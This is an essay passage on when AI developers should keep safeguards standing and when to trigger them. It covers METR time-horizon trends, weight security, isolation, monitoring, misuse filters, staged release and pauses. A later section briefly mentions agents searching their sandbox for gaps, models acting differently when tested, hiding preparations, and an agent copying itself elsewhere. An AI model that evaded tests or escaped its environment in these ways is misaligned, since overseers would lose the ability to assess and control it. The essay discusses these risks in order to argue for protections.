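While a company builds its safeguards, its models keep improving. The evaluation organization METR tracks this improvement by measuring models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27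 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

If a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of H, a safeguard with build time B needs a trigger no later than

H ÷ 2^(B ÷ 3.6)

where B is in months. A safeguard that takes six months needs a trigger at about a third of the dangerous level. One that takes a year needs it at a tenth, and one that takes three years at about a thousandth.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete a 2,000-hour project, about a working year. Work on a safeguard that takes three years to put in place would have had to start when models could complete two-hour projects. Public models passed that level in 2025, when they looked nowhere near dangerous. At the current pace, they would go from 27 hours to 2,000 in less than two years, so the safeguard would be more than a year late even if work began today.

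The time horizon is a rough measure, but its fast growth limits how much most errors matter. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date they cross a threshold by only about four months.

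*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a larger doubt. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage in the company's own work, and 41 times Google's figure. If real work improved at the same pace as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would put it about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be longer. That would give developers valuable time, though still less than the slowest security work needs.

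Growth is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Hacking is closer to the tasks where progress is fastest, because a program can check whether an attack worked, so triggers for hacking probably need the widest margins.

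Measurements of AI capabilities are becoming less reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that models were solving so many of its existing tasks that results depended more on how analysts processed them. METR has since added harder tasks, but it has to keep adding them. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, had already warned that developers would find it harder and harder to use a model's failure on a set of tasks to argue that it was safe. He suggested basing some triggers on other evidence, such as incident reports or how people use a model.

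Even a close investigation can leave it unclear whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research is a rough doubling of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same findings that the company had already crossed it.

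Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave one of the most important warning signs in AI visible mainly to the company that would have to act on it.

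### Sorting the safeguards

The cost rule favors keeping a safeguard in place at all times if the warning chain is weak or the safeguard takes a long time to build. Waiting for a trigger is better if the response is quick and keeping the safeguard on would be very burdensome.

| Safeguard | Time to put in place | Cost of starting it needlessly | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent weight-security measures | About a year | Slower work for staff | Standing |
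| Level 5 weight security | Years | Large costs in money and research speed | Build the slow parts now, switch on the rest later |
| Isolation of training and testing | Weeks to months | Less realistic training | Standing |
| Monitoring | Weeks to months | Extra computing and false alerts | Standing |
| Misuse filters | 7 months or more | Blocked harmless requests | Build early, start when in doubt, then keep |
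| Staged release | Days | Delay for most customers | Standing first stage, triggered extensions |
| Pauses | Seconds for one job | Lost research time | Triggered |

**Model-weight security.** A company cannot recall stolen weights, so triggering the safeguard after a theft is useless. The trigger has to be the model's growing ability, but the safeguard takes years to build and would almost always be ready too late. If q were 0.1 in the earlier example, a triggered safeguard would cost 20.2 a year, slightly more than having no protection.

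Full level 5 security at all times is also hard to justify. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, puts the cost of full-scale secure data centers in the tens of billions of dollars. Nevo recommends developing the tools now, but not necessarily using them all. If this raised the readiness cost in the example from 1 to 3 and q from 0.1 to 0.6, the total would fall from 20.2 to 13.3, slightly below the 14 for standing protection. Cutting the build time to six months would also allow the trigger to wait until models reached about a third of the dangerous level, where tests are more likely to detect something.

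Some standing measures can create lead time. The draft level 5 standard would physically limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 200 days, which gives the company many chances to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would interfere with legitimate work.

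**Isolation.** Developers have to test a model before they know how dangerous it is, so any capability threshold would trigger isolation too late. Isolation also protects against many problems, from a hostile agent to a badly configured task. Of the six safeguards, it probably has the strongest case for being standing.

**Monitoring.** Most triggers based on a model's behavior need a monitor to detect that behavior, so it makes little sense to wait for a warning before switching the monitor on. A monitor is valuable largely because it makes other safeguards work. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in q saves about 1.8 a year, so a monitor that raised q from 0.35 to 0.5 would be worth up to 2.7 a year, not counting anything it caught by itself.

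**Misuse filters** are more specialized. A filter for biological weapons does not prevent hacking, and it hinders biologists even when the model is too weak to help a terrorist. A trigger therefore makes sense, provided that the company builds the filter in advance and turns it on when tests can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic did this, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

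Once test results fall within Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", further tests are unlikely to give a clear reason to switch the filter back off. Filters for hacking questions need more exceptions, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Staged release, which gives a model to a small group before everyone else, creates lead time with little effort. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, and 1,000 early users each have 100 conversations a week for four weeks, the developer should expect to see it about four times. With 100 million users talking to the model at the same rate, the fault would appear about 100,000 times in the first week. A short first stage should be standard for every new frontier model, and developers should extend it after a worrying discovery.

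Giving trusted users early access will not reveal every risk, because those users are not trying to build weapons. The method fails for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Since the developer cannot take the weights back, it has to do all its checking before release.

Pauses have to be triggered, because a pause that is always in force is a ban. A ban may be the right policy for some systems, but it rests on a different argument. The means of pausing can still be in place at all times: a tested stop control, people with authority to use it, and an automatic halt for the clearest alarms.

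A developer should need very little evidence to make the first halt, because a one-day stop does little harm compared with a breach. A pause of several months needs a much stronger case, and the developer can use the short stop to find out whether it has one.

### Where the analogies fail

Unlike earthquakes, AI models can hide and adapt. OpenAI's agents searched their sandbox for gaps, and models can behave differently when they detect a test. Warning chains can therefore become less reliable and barriers weaker as models improve, even if both are well maintained.

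The hazard is also much less certain for AI than for earthquakes. Seismologists have centuries of records and can estimate roughly how often a great earthquake strikes, though even those estimates failed to settle the dispute in Memphis. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate h, and its true value changes every year.

Small changes can reverse the choice. In the example, the triggered safeguard cost clearly less than standing protection with h at 0.02 and q at 0.7. If the hazard rose to 0.03 and better-hidden abilities lowered q to 0.55, standing protection would cost 16 and the triggered safeguard 17.2. The optimal-protection model for building codes finds the right level once because it assumes a constant earthquake rate. A developer would have to repeat the calculation for each major AI model and start building for the hazard it expects when the safeguard is finished.

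Armies are a better comparison for deception. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt held repeated exercises to make its preparations look normal, and a capable model might do something similar. But Israeli analysts could still count Egypt's tanks, and a model's abilities can't be observed that directly.

The Maeslant barrier is also a misleading comparison because its engineers have studied the same machine for decades, and each test adds to what they know. A leading AI developer replaces its best model several times a year, and a monitor that caught every problem in the old model may miss some in the new one.

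Triggered safeguards suit AI better than earthquakes, because a developer can pause a model it runs on its own computers, while nobody can stop an earthquake. This advantage ends once someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or an agent copies itself elsewhere. Standing safeguards are most valuable where they guard against these events, because nobody can switch the model off afterward.

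### Objections to standing safeguards

Standing safeguards may guard against the wrong threat. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, grants that safety standards written too early could be badly designed and obstruct progress. One concrete reason to worry, from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is that much of a developer's advantage lies in research ideas, which are spread across documents, experiments and people's heads. A rival can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Securing model weights, however well, would not prevent that, and a rival with the ideas could train a similar model.

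Under the cost rule, standing protection in the example is worse than nothing if it prevents less than half of the expected loss. A safeguard that is 80% effective against the threat it was designed for would prevent less than half if the chance of facing that threat, rather than another, were under about 63%.

This is a good reason to choose general safeguards, such as isolation, over ones designed for one predicted failure, but a weaker reason to wait. Karnofsky recommends adopting imperfect protections early and revising them often, as technology companies do with their products, because solid evidence may not exist until the dangerous models do. Software is easier to revise than a secure data center, so the expensive, permanent protections deserve the most skepticism before anyone builds them.

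A standing safeguard can also become less effective through neglect or because models get better at finding gaps. In the example, a drop in effectiveness from 0.8 to 0.5 would wipe out the safeguard's net benefit, so its yearly cost has to include regular test attacks. Nevo proposes that government hackers attack the most important AI systems every quarter, using the methods of a hostile state, and that companies quickly fix any weaknesses the hackers find. If such tests cost 1 a year and kept effectiveness from falling by a tenth, they would save 2.

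Triggered safeguards also decay, and people are less likely to notice. People complain when a filter that runs all day breaks, but an emergency procedure can be out of date for years before anyone tries to use it.

The strongest practical complaint about standing safeguards is that they burden companies whose models are harmless. Painter reports hearing from one person at a small AI company that strict security might mean moving its whole team of about 30 from research to security. A triggered safeguard would burden such a company far less. Painter adds that a well-defined trigger can persuade leaders to hire security staff early, since they can see that inadequate security may delay their next model.

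The choice depends largely on whether a safeguard's cost rises with the number of models it covers. A developer can put every model in the same sandbox, so covering one more costs little. When each model needs separate work, a crude test of which models to cover can save money. Suppose that 5 models in 100 are dangerous and protecting each model costs $1 million. Protecting all 100 would cost $100 million, or $20 million per dangerous model. A test based on training compute that excluded 80 of the harmless models and none of the dangerous ones would cut that to $4 million. Small companies could also rent space in a shared secure facility instead of building their own. Nevo suggests starting with small government-backed prototypes, which could also house models found to be dangerous only after training.
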